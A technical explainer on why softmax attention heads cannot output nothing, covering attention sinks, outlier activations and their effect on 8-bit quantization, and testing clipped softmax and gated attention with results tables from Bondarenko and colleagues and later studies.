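# Clipped softmax, off-by-one softmax and learned sink logits: letting an attention head output nothing

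## Why a softmax attention head cannot output nothing

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention heads to move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens it may read, and the softmax function forces those weights to sum to one, so the head always has to read something. In trained models, the unneeded attention goes to a token that carries little information, usually the first one, which researchers call an attention sink. These models also develop a few internal values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and one explanation is that these outliers arise because a head has no way to read nothing.

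Three changes to the softmax let a head output nothing. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, at the chip company Qualcomm, proposed clipped softmax in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). Evan Miller proposed the off-by-one softmax in a blog post the same year. In 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with a learned sink logit in each head.

### Inside one attention head

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back, so a layer with nothing to contribute should add zero. A head performs a no-op when it adds nothing, or almost nothing, to a token's residual stream.

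Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query of token *i* encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key of token *j* encodes what kind token *j* has, and the value of token *j* is the content that gets copied if the two match. The head scores each pair with a dot product, scaled by the length *d* of the query and key vectors:

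$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This score is the attention logit. Softmax turns the logits into weights, and the head's output is the sum of the value vectors under those weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}} \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

A last matrix maps the output to the width of the residual stream, where the model adds it to whatever is already there.

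If a query has three tokens to read, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their sum is 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If none of the three tokens is useful and all three logits are −10, the exponentials are tiny but equal, so each token still gets a weight of one third. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so uniformly low logits give the same weights as uniformly high ones.

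Widening the gap between the largest logit and the others shrinks the smaller weights, but they never reach zero because an exponential is always positive. For example, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.99991, 0.000045 and 0.000045. As the gap grows, any weight the second and third tokens lose goes to the first.

The output is therefore always a weighted average of value vectors. This average is near zero if the vectors cancel, but that is hard to arrange for every possible text. Trained models instead get an average near zero by putting most of the weight on short value vectors.

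### How trained models imitate a no-op

Researchers first noticed the pattern in BERT, a 2018 model from Google that reads text in both directions and marks the end of each segment with a separator token, written [SEP]. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. In one head of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs with 87% accuracy, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP], which receives the attention when the head's function does not apply.

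Clark and colleagues found that when the heads process [SEP] itself, over 90% of their attention goes to the two separators. This counts against the idea that [SEP] collects a summary of its segment for other heads to use, since the heads should then attend broadly. The researchers also measured how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention barely affect the loss. They suggested that the separator works as a "no-op".

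A large weight on [SEP] adds little to a head's output only if the token's value vector is short. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector after the head's output matrix. By that measure, [SEP] contributed little despite its large weights. Across BERT's heads, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP] and −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so the separator's vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger. For example, if a sink with a value vector of length 0.05 takes 98% of the weight and vectors of length 1 share the other 2%, the output has a length of at most 0.07, compared with 1 for a head that puts all its weight on one ordinary token.

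Most language models since BERT are causal, meaning that each token can read only itself and the tokens before it. In these models the sink is usually the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. It comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node with edges leading in and none leading out, as MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains. Xiao and colleagues argue that the first token takes this role because it is the only one visible to all the others, which makes it the easiest for training to turn into a shared sink. Because the first token can read only itself, the rest of the text never alters its vector, so it is a steady target for attention.

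The content of the first few tokens hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues limited Llama-2-13B to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book. Once the opening tokens dropped out of this window, perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss; lower is better) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60.

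An attention sink can form without a dedicated start-of-text token. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a model trained without one forms a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first, while a model trained with one always present loses its sink when the token is missing. *From Attention to Activation* reports that in popular models such as Llama, 98% of heads give their largest weight to the first token.

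Vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, have neither separators nor a causal mask. In a small one with 22 million parameters, Bondarenko and colleagues found a head that gave most of its attention to a few uninformative patches, for example in the background. These patches had smaller value vectors than the others, though not as close to zero as in BERT.

Idle heads in language models also output only approximately nothing. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) isolated the part of the attention output that comes from sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B and found it almost identical at every position and very similar across inputs. An idle head in that model therefore adds a nearly fixed vector, much like the constant term in a linear equation.

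*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need a sink for one class of tasks, in which the model must act when a trigger token appears and otherwise do nothing. Any one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero on such a task must put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the paper proves only that at least one layer must do this at some position without a trigger. Attention that replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, can do the task without a sink.

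### Outliers, and what they do to 8-bit arithmetic

In a trained model's residual stream, a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, have values far larger than the rest across many tokens. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) count a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it reaches a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 outlier values per 2,048-token sequence, all in six coordinates.

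A massive activation is an extreme value in a few coordinates at a few tokens, most often the first. Sun and colleagues count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value they list is 2,622, against a median of 0.2, and at most four of some 40,000 values in a layer's output qualify. These values occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break, and attention concentrates on the same tokens. Sun and colleagues also found ten outlier dimensions in the same model, but neither 1415 nor 2533 was among them. A change to the softmax could therefore remove massive activations and leave outlier dimensions in place, or the reverse.

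Two summary numbers recur in the experiments. The maximum infinity norm is the largest absolute value in an activation tensor, averaged over the evaluation data. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean of } (x-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A thousand values split evenly between 1 and −1 have a kurtosis of 1, and adding a single value of 100 raises it to about 825. Doubling every activation doubles the maximum infinity norm and leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so the two need not move together.

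Engineers care about outliers because of quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster and needs less memory. W8A8 means that both the weights and the activations are 8-bit integers. In the simplest scheme, which Dettmers and colleagues call absmax, the largest absolute value in the tensor maps to 127 and everything else scales with it:

$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{round}\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max|x|}\right)$$

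The gap between neighbouring representable values is then max|x|/127. The table shows four activations after conversion to 8 bits and back, first on their own and then in a tensor that also contains one large value.

| Original value | No outlier (step 0.016) | With an outlier of 60 (step 0.47) | With an outlier of 600 (step 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.299 | 0.47 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.803 | −0.94 | 0 |
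| 1.1 | 1.102 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 | 1.89 | 0 |

Real models can do worse than the last column shows. With the LLaMA2-7B figures above, the step would be about 21, and all but a hundred or so of the 40,000 values would round to zero. *SmoothQuant* (2022) reports that outliers about 100 times larger than other activations typically leave an ordinary coordinate with two or three distinct values out of 256. Dettmers and colleagues found that absmax rounding raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than that of a model half its size rounded the same way.

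The model's predictions depend on the large values, so cutting them off does not solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite. When they set the activations to their average values instead, perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47. Dettmers and colleagues keep the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the rest in 8, which preserves accuracy but requires two kinds of arithmetic.

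Sinks and outliers also make it harder to work out how a model computes its answers. A map of attention weights shows large weights on a token that contributes almost nothing, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for [SEP]. Comparisons between activation vectors can also mislead. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that in most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two early language models, any two tokens in first position have a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means that the vectors point in the same direction), because a few large coordinates dominate the others. The average for tokens elsewhere is about 0.6. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a small number of learned features that a person can inspect, use some of those limited features to represent the massive values. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing the dominant direction before the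 autoencoder and restoring it afterwards made the reconstruction of the rest of the vector more accurate. In GPT-2, about 84% of the improvement was at ordinary tokens.

### A four-step hypothesis about where outliers come from

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that the missing no-op produces the outliers. They first fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They then recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the output of layer 10 and 11's feed-forward networks, which process each token separately after attention. Over 97% of these outliers were at [SEP], full stops and commas.

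Coordinate 180 had the most outliers in both layers. BERT divides 768 coordinates among 12 heads, 64 to each, and coordinate 180 falls in head 3's share. That head put almost all its attention on the same delimiter tokens where the outliers appeared, and those tokens had small value vectors. On some inputs it moved part of its attention to other tokens and so made a partial update. The match between tokens is stronger evidence than the match between coordinate and head, because coordinate 180 does not strictly belong to head 3. Each BERT head computes its queries and keys from all 768 coordinates, and a final matrix mixes the heads' outputs. In the vision transformer, too, most outliers were at patches that a head in the next layer attended to.

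They built a four-step argument from these observations. First, for some tokens the loss is lower if a head leaves the residual stream unchanged (a no-op), so the head learns to put its weight on common, uninformative tokens with small value vectors.

Suppose a sink competes with 127 other tokens that all have the same logit, and the head should give those tokens 1% of its attention in total. The sink's logit must then exceed theirs by ln(99 × 127), or about 9.4. Each further tenfold cut in their share adds about 2.3 to the required gap, and reducing their share to exactly zero would take an infinite gap.

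The third step is that layer normalisation makes that gap harder to produce. It rescales each token's vector to a standard size before attention reads it, which shrinks a large coordinate, so the feed-forward network of the previous layer has to produce a still larger one to compensate. Consider a vector of 768 coordinates in which one has the value *M* and the others have a magnitude of about 1. Dividing by the root mean square turns an *M* of 10 into 9.4, an *M* of 100 into 26.7 and an *M* of 1,000 into 27.7, which is about the maximum possible, the square root of 768. Raising *M* beyond about 100 therefore barely increases the large coordinate after normalisation, but it continues to shrink the others, from 0.27 at an *M* of 100 to 0.03 at 1,000. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the same effect in trained models, where normalisation turns the vectors of tokens with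 massive activations into sparse, nearly constant ones, whose keys then attract queries from everywhere else. This supports the third step and suggests that the values also grow so large because they make the sink look the same in every text.

The last step explains why the growth continues. The derivative of a softmax weight with respect to any logit is

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_i(\delta_{ij} - \alpha_j)$$

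with δ equal to 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. With two or more tokens and finite logits it is never exactly zero. As long as a smaller weight on the other tokens would lower the loss, each training update widens the gap a little more, and the outliers grow with the length of training. The derivative does shrink along with the weights, so the argument gives the direction of the growth and says little about its speed.

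Finding sinks and outliers at the same tokens does not show which causes which, or whether something else causes both. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, treat the no-op account as one of the most influential explanations of sinks, but note that it does not explain how the value vectors of sink tokens become small. Among rival accounts, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute the unusual coordinates to the Adam optimiser. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) derives both sinks and large activations from the way softmax behaves in training. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks follow from massive activations and are not an artefact of softmax. A training run can test the four-step hypothesis,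 which predicts that large outliers should not form if a softmax can reach exactly zero at a finite logit gap, because the pressure behind steps two to four disappears.

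## Clipped softmax: the formula and the original experiments

To test the four-step hypothesis, Bondarenko and colleagues replaced softmax with clipped softmax, which can reach exactly zero at a finite logit gap, and trained three kinds of transformer with it from scratch. The outliers almost disappeared in BERT. They also shrank in a small vision transformer, though an extra normalisation layer had the same effect without changing the softmax. Clipped softmax failed in OPT-125M, a small causal language model, where the paper's other proposal, a gate on each head's output, worked much better.

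### Stretching and clipping the weights

Clipped softmax takes the ordinary softmax weight of a token, written *p* here, stretches it and then cuts it back:

$$\text{clipped weight} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,p + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Clipped softmax stretches the softmax outputs from the range 0 to 1 onto the slightly wider range γ to ζ, then turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The stretch factors, ζ (at least 1) and γ (at most 0), are constants that the engineer picks before training. With ζ = 1 and γ = 0, the function is ordinary softmax.

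Solving for the points where the stretched weight equals 0 and 1 gives two thresholds:

$$p_{\text{zero}} = \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta - \gamma} \qquad p_{\text{one}} = \frac{1 - \gamma}{\zeta - \gamma}$$

Weights below the first threshold become exactly 0, and weights above the second become exactly 1. If ζ = 1, the second threshold is 1, so only the lower clip has an effect.

The formula comes from work on pruning. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) attached a random gate between 0 and 1 to each part of a network that they might remove. They stretched the gate's distribution, for example to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and then clipped it to between 0 and 1, so that a gate could be exactly 0 and still be trained by gradient descent.

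Suppose a head attends to 128 tokens, with ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03. The zero threshold is 0.03/1.03, or about 0.029. If the head spreads its attention evenly, each token has a weight of 1/128, or about 0.008. Clipping sets all 128 weights to zero, so the head outputs exactly zero. With γ = −0.003, the threshold is about 0.003, and every weight stays above zero. The table shows how much total weight is left for four patterns of attention.

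| Softmax weights over 128 tokens | Total after clipping, γ = −0.003 | Total after clipping, γ = −0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Even, 0.0078 each | 0.619 | 0 |
| Ten tokens at 0.05, the rest share 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.215 |
| One token at 0.5, the rest share 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.485 |
| One token at 0.9, the rest share 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.897 |

The figure 0.619 appears three times because no weight in those patterns falls below the lower threshold. The weights over *T* tokens then always add up to ζ + (*T* − 1)γ, as Liao and Monz (2024) note in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*

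The last column also shows a drawback. Clipping removes little attention weight from a head that concentrates on one token, but a lot from a head that spreads its attention over many. With γ = −0.03, a head that averages evenly over 35 or more tokens outputs zero, whether that average is useful or the head has found nothing relevant.

Clipping also changes the head's gradients during training. The derivative of an unclipped weight with respect to any logit is the ordinary softmax derivative multiplied by ζ − γ, while the derivative of a clipped weight is zero. Bondarenko and colleagues expected the zero gradient to stop outliers from growing.

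The logit of a clipped token can still receive some gradient, because it remains in the softmax denominator and so affects the weights that aren't clipped. If the only unclipped weight belongs to a sink with a short value vector, that gradient is small. If every weight in the row is zero, the head gets no gradient from that query token. A head that outputs zero by mistake can therefore recover only through gradients from other tokens or changes in earlier layers. Louizos and colleagues also mention sparse gradients as a drawback of their method, but the random noise in their gates smooths the clip on average, and clipped softmax has no such noise.

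### The condition for complete silence

Bondarenko and colleagues found good values of γ by experiment. A little algebra, which is not in their paper, gives the point at which a head can output exactly zero.

A row of weights vanishes if its largest weight is at or below the zero threshold. The largest of *T* weights that sum to one is at least 1/*T*, and equals 1/*T* only when attention is perfectly even. Some pattern of attention can therefore produce a zero output only if

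$$\frac{1}{T} \le \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta - \gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad -\gamma\,(T - 1) \ge \zeta$$

Since the average attention weight is 1/*T*, Bondarenko and colleagues tie γ to the sequence length by setting γ = −α/*T*. This α is a single positive constant and has nothing to do with the attention weights α<sub>ij</sub>. With ζ = 1, the condition becomes

$$\alpha \ge \frac{T}{T - 1}$$

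which is 1.008 for 128 tokens and 1.002 for 512. Below that value, a head always outputs something, as it does with ordinary softmax.

An α only just above 1 is of little practical use, because the head can then output zero only when its attention is almost perfectly even. Weights are clipped to zero at or below α/(*T* + α), which is roughly α times the average weight. If 127 of 128 tokens have equal logits, the remaining token's weight is clipped to zero only if its logit is at most 0.24 above the others at α = 1.28, or 1.16 above them at α = 3.2. A larger α therefore lets the head output zero despite ordinary variation between logits, but it also removes more of the broad averages that a head may need.

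### BERT

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base, which has 109 million parameters, on its usual task of filling in masked words. They trained it for a million steps on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, with sequences of 128 tokens. They then converted the model to 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8) without further training, using 16 batches of training data to set the range of the activations. They measured the maximum infinity norm and the kurtosis at the output of the attention layers.

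With γ = −0.025 and ζ = 1, the infinity norm fell from 735 to 21.5 and the kurtosis from 3,076 to 80. Full-precision perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.39. After 8-bit quantization, the standard model's perplexity was 1,294, while the clipped model's was 4.52, nearly as good as the standard model in full precision.

The researchers varied the two stretch factors separately to see which mattered. Raising ζ to 1.03 with γ at 0 left the infinity norm at 741 and the quantized perplexity at 1,469. Lowering γ to −0.03 with ζ at 1 brought the norm down to 20 and the perplexity to 4.55. Changing both gave 22 and 4.56, no better than lowering γ alone, so the improvement comes from allowing weights of exactly zero. The gradients suggest why raising ζ doesn't help. With ζ = 1.03, a sink's weight stops changing once its softmax probability passes 0.971, but the small weights on the other tokens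 stay positive, and their gradients keep pushing the logits apart.

The table combines this test with a finer sweep of γ from the *Supplementary materials for Quantizable Transformers* (2023). All rows have ζ = 1, and α is 128 times the magnitude of γ.

| γ | α | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard softmax) | 0 | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
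| −0.003 | 0.38 | 4.46 | 688 | 2,149 | 636 |
| −0.005 | 0.64 | 4.44 | 407 | 1,963 | 75.3 |
| −0.01 | 1.28 | 4.35 | 198 | 1,581 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | 1.92 | 4.37 | 38.9 | 165 | 4.54 |
| −0.02 | 2.56 | 4.39 | 31.7 | 90 | 4.56 |
| −0.025 | 3.20 | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| −0.03 | 3.84 | 4.41 | 20.4 | 79 | 4.55 |
| −0.04 | 5.12 | 4.51 | 19.8 | 85 | 4.65 |

The condition for a head to output exactly zero fits these numbers fairly well. At α = 0.38 no head can do so, and the outliers are almost as large as before. At α = 1.28 a head can do so only if its attention is nearly even, and the outliers are partly reduced. From about α = 2 upwards the outliers are small. But the change is gradual, and the infinity norm has already fallen by almost half at α = 0.64, where an output of exactly zero is still impossible, so something else must contribute to the reduction.

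The row for γ = −0.003 doesn't fit the original hypothesis well. With 128 tokens, a sink whose logit is 5.3 above the other 127, if those are all equal, already cuts their weights to exactly zero. According to the hypothesis, the pressure towards larger gaps should end there, but the infinity norm still reached 688. One possible reason is that a head with this setting still needs a sink, unlike a head that can output zero by attending evenly. It keeps at least 62% of its total weight and has to put it on a token with a short value vector to keep its output small, so the model must still mark some token as the sink.

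In a second experiment, Bondarenko and colleagues tested whether one value of α suits different sequence lengths. They trained a six-layer version of BERT for 500,000 steps on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, with maximum lengths from 32 to 256 tokens and α from 1/4 to 8. Values between 2 and 4 greatly reduced the outliers at every length while keeping perplexity good. This range is clearly above the minimum α that lets a head output nothing, so a head can still do so when its logits are somewhat uneven.

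The best perplexity in the table, 4.35, occurs at γ = −0.01, where the outliers are still fairly large, so removing them does not fully explain the gain in perplexity. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest clipped softmax makes no-ops easier to learn, but they are cautious because the gain does not appear at every setting and may not carry over to larger models.

The quantized perplexity of 1,294 also exaggerates the practical advantage. It varied by about 1,046 between repeats, and it depends on setting the range of the weights simply from their minimum to their maximum. When the researchers instead chose the range that minimised the squared rounding error, the standard model reached a perplexity of 6.49 with only 6-bit weights, and the clipped-softmax model reached 4.56. They explain that this choice also happens to clip the activations by about the right amount. With 6 bits for both weights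 and activations, the standard model's perplexity was 42.8 and the clipped model's was 6.64.

Clipped softmax adds little to training time. The BERT run took 93.6 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 92.8 hours for standard softmax.

### The vision transformer

The vision experiment used ViT-S/16, the small vision transformer described earlier, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. In the paper's summary of results, clipped softmax reduces the infinity norm from 359 to 73.7 and the kurtosis from 1,018 to 22.9. It also raises accuracy after quantization from 69.24% to 79.77%.

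The clipped-softmax model in that summary comparison also has an extra layer normalisation that the standard model lacks. Bondarenko and colleagues added it where the model converts image patches into vectors, because they had noticed that some outliers arise there, before the first attention layer. The detailed results separate the effects of the two changes.

| Extra normalisation | Softmax | Accuracy | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 accuracy |
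|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Standard | 80.75% | 359 | 1,018 | 69.24% |
| No | Clipped, γ = −0.003 | 80.24% | 69.3 | 25.6 | 78.71% |
| Yes | Standard | 80.98% | 81.1 | 24.5 | 79.62% |
| Yes | Clipped, γ = −0.0001 | 80.89% | 73.7 | 22.9 | 79.77% |

With the extra normalisation, standard softmax does about as well as clipped softmax. The clipped model in the last row barely clips, because the vision transformer processes 197 tokens (196 patches and one token for the whole image), and at that length a γ of −0.0001 can remove at most 2% of a head's total weight. The improvement in the summary therefore comes almost entirely from the normalisation layer.

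The first two rows are a fair test of clipped softmax itself. It cut the infinity norm by a factor of five and raised quantized accuracy by more than nine percentage points, but lowered full-precision accuracy by half a point.

However, this result does not fit the silence condition, because for 197 tokens a γ of −0.003 corresponds to an α of about 0.6, which is too small for any head to output exactly zero. In a shorter sweep of 150 training epochs (passes through the training images), also without the extra normalisation, the infinity norm was 426 with standard softmax, 99 at γ = −0.003 and 391 at γ = −0.01. The last setting corresponds to an α of about 2, which worked well in BERT and allows a head to output exactly zero. At γ = −0.03, accuracy dropped from 78.8% to 70.3%. The ability to output exactly zero may matter in BERT, but the vision transformer lost most of its outliers without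 it.

### The failure on OPT-125M

OPT is a family of causal language models from Meta. Bondarenko and colleagues trained its 125-million-parameter version on the same text as BERT, with sequences of 512 tokens, for 125,000 steps. In their summary, clipped softmax raises perplexity from 15.84 to 16.29, kurtosis from 1,778 to 19,728, and quantized perplexity from 21.18 to 37.20, but lowers the infinity norm from 340 to 63.2. The researchers had no explanation and left the question to future work.

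The summary again compares different set-ups. Weight decay is a standard training technique that continually shrinks a model's weights towards zero. By default it does not apply to the scale weights of layer normalisation, but the researchers had found that including them made the outliers smaller. They therefore applied it to these weights in all the clipped-softmax runs, but not in the summary's standard model. The next table adds a standard model trained with the same weight decay as the clipped-softmax runs. Its last column, calculated from the formula rather than measured, gives the number of positions at which a head can never output exactly zero.

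| Softmax | Extra weight decay | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity | Positions that cannot be silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.18 | 512 |
| Standard | Yes | 15.96 | 87.7 | 2,080 | 39.46 | 512 |
| Clipped, α = 1 | Yes | 15.99 | 106 | 5,764 | 185 | 512 |
| Clipped, α = 2 | Yes | 15.90 | 102 | 11,290 | 60.9 | 256 |
| Clipped, α = 4 | Yes | 15.86 | 83.1 | 17,174 | 84.6 | 128 |
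| Clipped, α = 8 | Yes | 16.13 | 61.5 | 19,204 | 42.6 | 64 |
| Clipped, α = 12 | Yes | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 | 37.2 | 43 |

Weight decay accounts for most of the fall in the infinity norm, since it reduces the standard model's value from 340 to 87.7. It also accounts for the apparent damage to the quantized model. With the same weight decay, the standard model's quantized perplexity is 39.46 ± 17, which is no better than the clipped model's 37.20. Kurtosis still rises when weight decay is held constant, from 2,080 to 19,728 at α = 12, and it increases with every step up in α. No setting of clipped softmax came close to the ordinary OPT model's quantized perplexity of 21.18.

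Causal attention may be part of the problem. In BERT every token reads the whole sequence, whereas in OPT the token at position *n* reads only *n* tokens. The researchers set γ once, from the full length *T*. At position *n* the condition for a zero output is

$$n \ge 1 + \frac{T}{\alpha}$$

so heads cannot be completely silent at roughly the first *T*/α positions. The first token is the extreme case. It can read only itself, so its softmax weight is 1 and stays at 1 after clipping.

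A fixed γ also makes the strength of a head's output depend on position. With α = 12, the weights of a head that spreads its attention evenly sum to 0.79 at position 10, 0.09 at position 40 and 0 from position 44 onwards. Liao and Monz blame this mismatch for the failure on OPT.

Heads' inability to output nothing at early positions cannot fully explain the extreme values. As α rises from 1 to 12, the number of positions with this limitation falls from 512 to 43. If those positions produced the extreme values, kurtosis should fall too, but it more than triples.

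Kurtosis can also rise without any value growing. If a normally distributed quantity becomes zero in all but a fraction *f* of cases, its kurtosis rises from 3 to 3/*f*. Clipping makes heads output zero at many tokens, so it could raise the kurtosis of the attention output in this way. But for zeros alone to raise it to 19,728, only about one value in 6,600 could be nonzero. Zeros are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, and the poor quantized perplexity shows that the 8-bit models have a real problem.

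### A gate on each head's output

The second proposal in the paper leaves the softmax alone and multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. Su and colleagues treat such gates as a separate family of remedies from changes to the softmax. For a head that reads token *i*'s input vector *x*<sub>i</sub>, the output becomes

$$o_i = \sigma\big(G(x_i)\big) \sum_j p_{ij} v_j \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

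where *p*<sub>ij</sub> are the ordinary softmax weights, *v*<sub>j</sub> the value vectors and σ the sigmoid function. *G* is a small learned function that produces one score per head and token. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum of the head's 64-coordinate share of the input vector, plus a constant. BERT needs 780 extra parameters per layer for this, which adds less than 0.009% to the size of the model.

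A gate score of −4.6 reduces the head's output to 1% of its normal size, regardless of how many tokens the head attends to. A gated head can therefore output almost nothing without a large logit gap or a sink with a short value vector.

The constant in *G* determines how far the gates are open when training starts. If they start almost fully open, the model behaves much like a standard one and develops strong outliers, while starting them almost closed keeps the outliers small but makes the model perform badly. Starting gate values between 0.25 and 0.9 worked for BERT, and between 0.1 and 0.5 for the vision transformer.

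In BERT, the gate was less effective than clipped softmax. The best version, which used a small neural network for *G*, had an infinity norm of 39.2, a kurtosis of 201 and a quantized perplexity of 4.65. The infinity norm and kurtosis varied widely between runs. In the vision transformer without the extra normalisation, a gate gave 80.62% accuracy in full precision and 79.16% after quantization, both slightly better than clipped softmax.

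The two methods differ most on OPT. The gate worked with and without the extra weight decay, and Bondarenko and colleagues also tried it on larger OPT models, which they trained for 100,000 steps.

| OPT model | Attention | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, no extra weight decay | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.18 |
| 125M, no extra weight decay | Gated | 15.50 | 35.8 | 59.0 | 16.25 |
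| 125M, extra weight decay | Standard | 15.96 | 87.7 | 2,080 | 39.46 |
| 125M, extra weight decay | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.02 |
| 350M | Standard | 13.19 | 253 | 2,689 | 37.52 |
| 350M | Gated | 13.01 | 65.4 | 261 | 14.42 |
| 1.3B | Standard | 12.13 | 428 | 2,756 | 989.6 |
| 1.3B | Gated | 12.21 | 67.2 | 444 | 29.95 |

At 125 million parameters, the gate improved perplexity and almost closed the gap between the full-precision and 8-bit models. The benefit was smaller in larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the gate still cut the infinity norm by a factor of six, but quantization raised perplexity from 12.21 to 29.95, which was worse than the 8-bit perplexity of the smallest gated model.

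These results also bear on the hypothesis, because a sigmoid, like a softmax, never reaches exactly zero. In principle, a gate score can therefore keep drifting down for as long as training lasts. Yet gated OPT models had far smaller outliers than those with clipped softmax, which can produce exact zeros. At least in OPT, an easy way to output almost nothing seems to matter more than an exact zero. The comparison does not fully isolate this effect, because a gate also lets the model scale a head's output up and down for each token, which may help in other ways.

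The simplest gate increased training time by 3% to 8%, and the version with a small neural network increased it by about 21% to 28%. Researchers have since applied gating to larger models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a sigmoid gate after attention reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

Both proposals are meant for models trained from scratch, which is expensive for large models, so Bondarenko and colleagues also tried adding gates to the published OPT-1.3B model and training it for another 4,000 steps. They doubled the gate's output and started each gate half open, so that the model initially behaved almost as before. With gates, perplexity was 29.18, compared with 29.46 after the same amount of extra training without them. The infinity norm was 50.9 instead of 79.3, and the kurtosis was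 665 instead of 2,086. The gated training also included a small penalty on large feed-forward outputs, so the gates may not account for all of the improvement.

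## Later tests of clipped softmax and similar rectified functions

The original experiments evaluated clipped softmax mainly by perplexity, on text of the same length as in training. In later tests, clipped softmax made BERT much less accurate after fine-tuning, and adjusting the clip to the length of the text recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Results in causal models are mixed. A similar function slightly raised task scores at 1.2 billion parameters, but that study did not measure outliers.

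### Lower accuracy after fine-tuning

Liao and Monz pretrained BERT-base on sequences of 128 tokens, once with standard softmax and once with clipped softmax (ζ = 1, γ = −0.025). As in the original experiments, the clipped model had slightly lower perplexity (4.51 against 4.71), and its perplexity rose far less after 8-bit quantization (to 4.93, against 4,613 for the standard model).

They then fine-tuned both models in full precision on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The standard model averaged 81.7 and the clipped model 68.2. On MNLI the score fell only from 83.1 to 81.0. On STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, the correlation with human ratings fell from 85.3 to 41.8 (out of 100).

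Liao and Monz blame sequence length, which is constant in pretraining but varies in fine-tuning. With a fixed γ, the attention weights before clipping sum to ζ + (*T* − 1)γ, which changes with the sequence length *T*. Taken literally, this explanation can't describe their BERT model, because at 128 tokens the formula gives a total of −2.175, and clipped weights are never negative.

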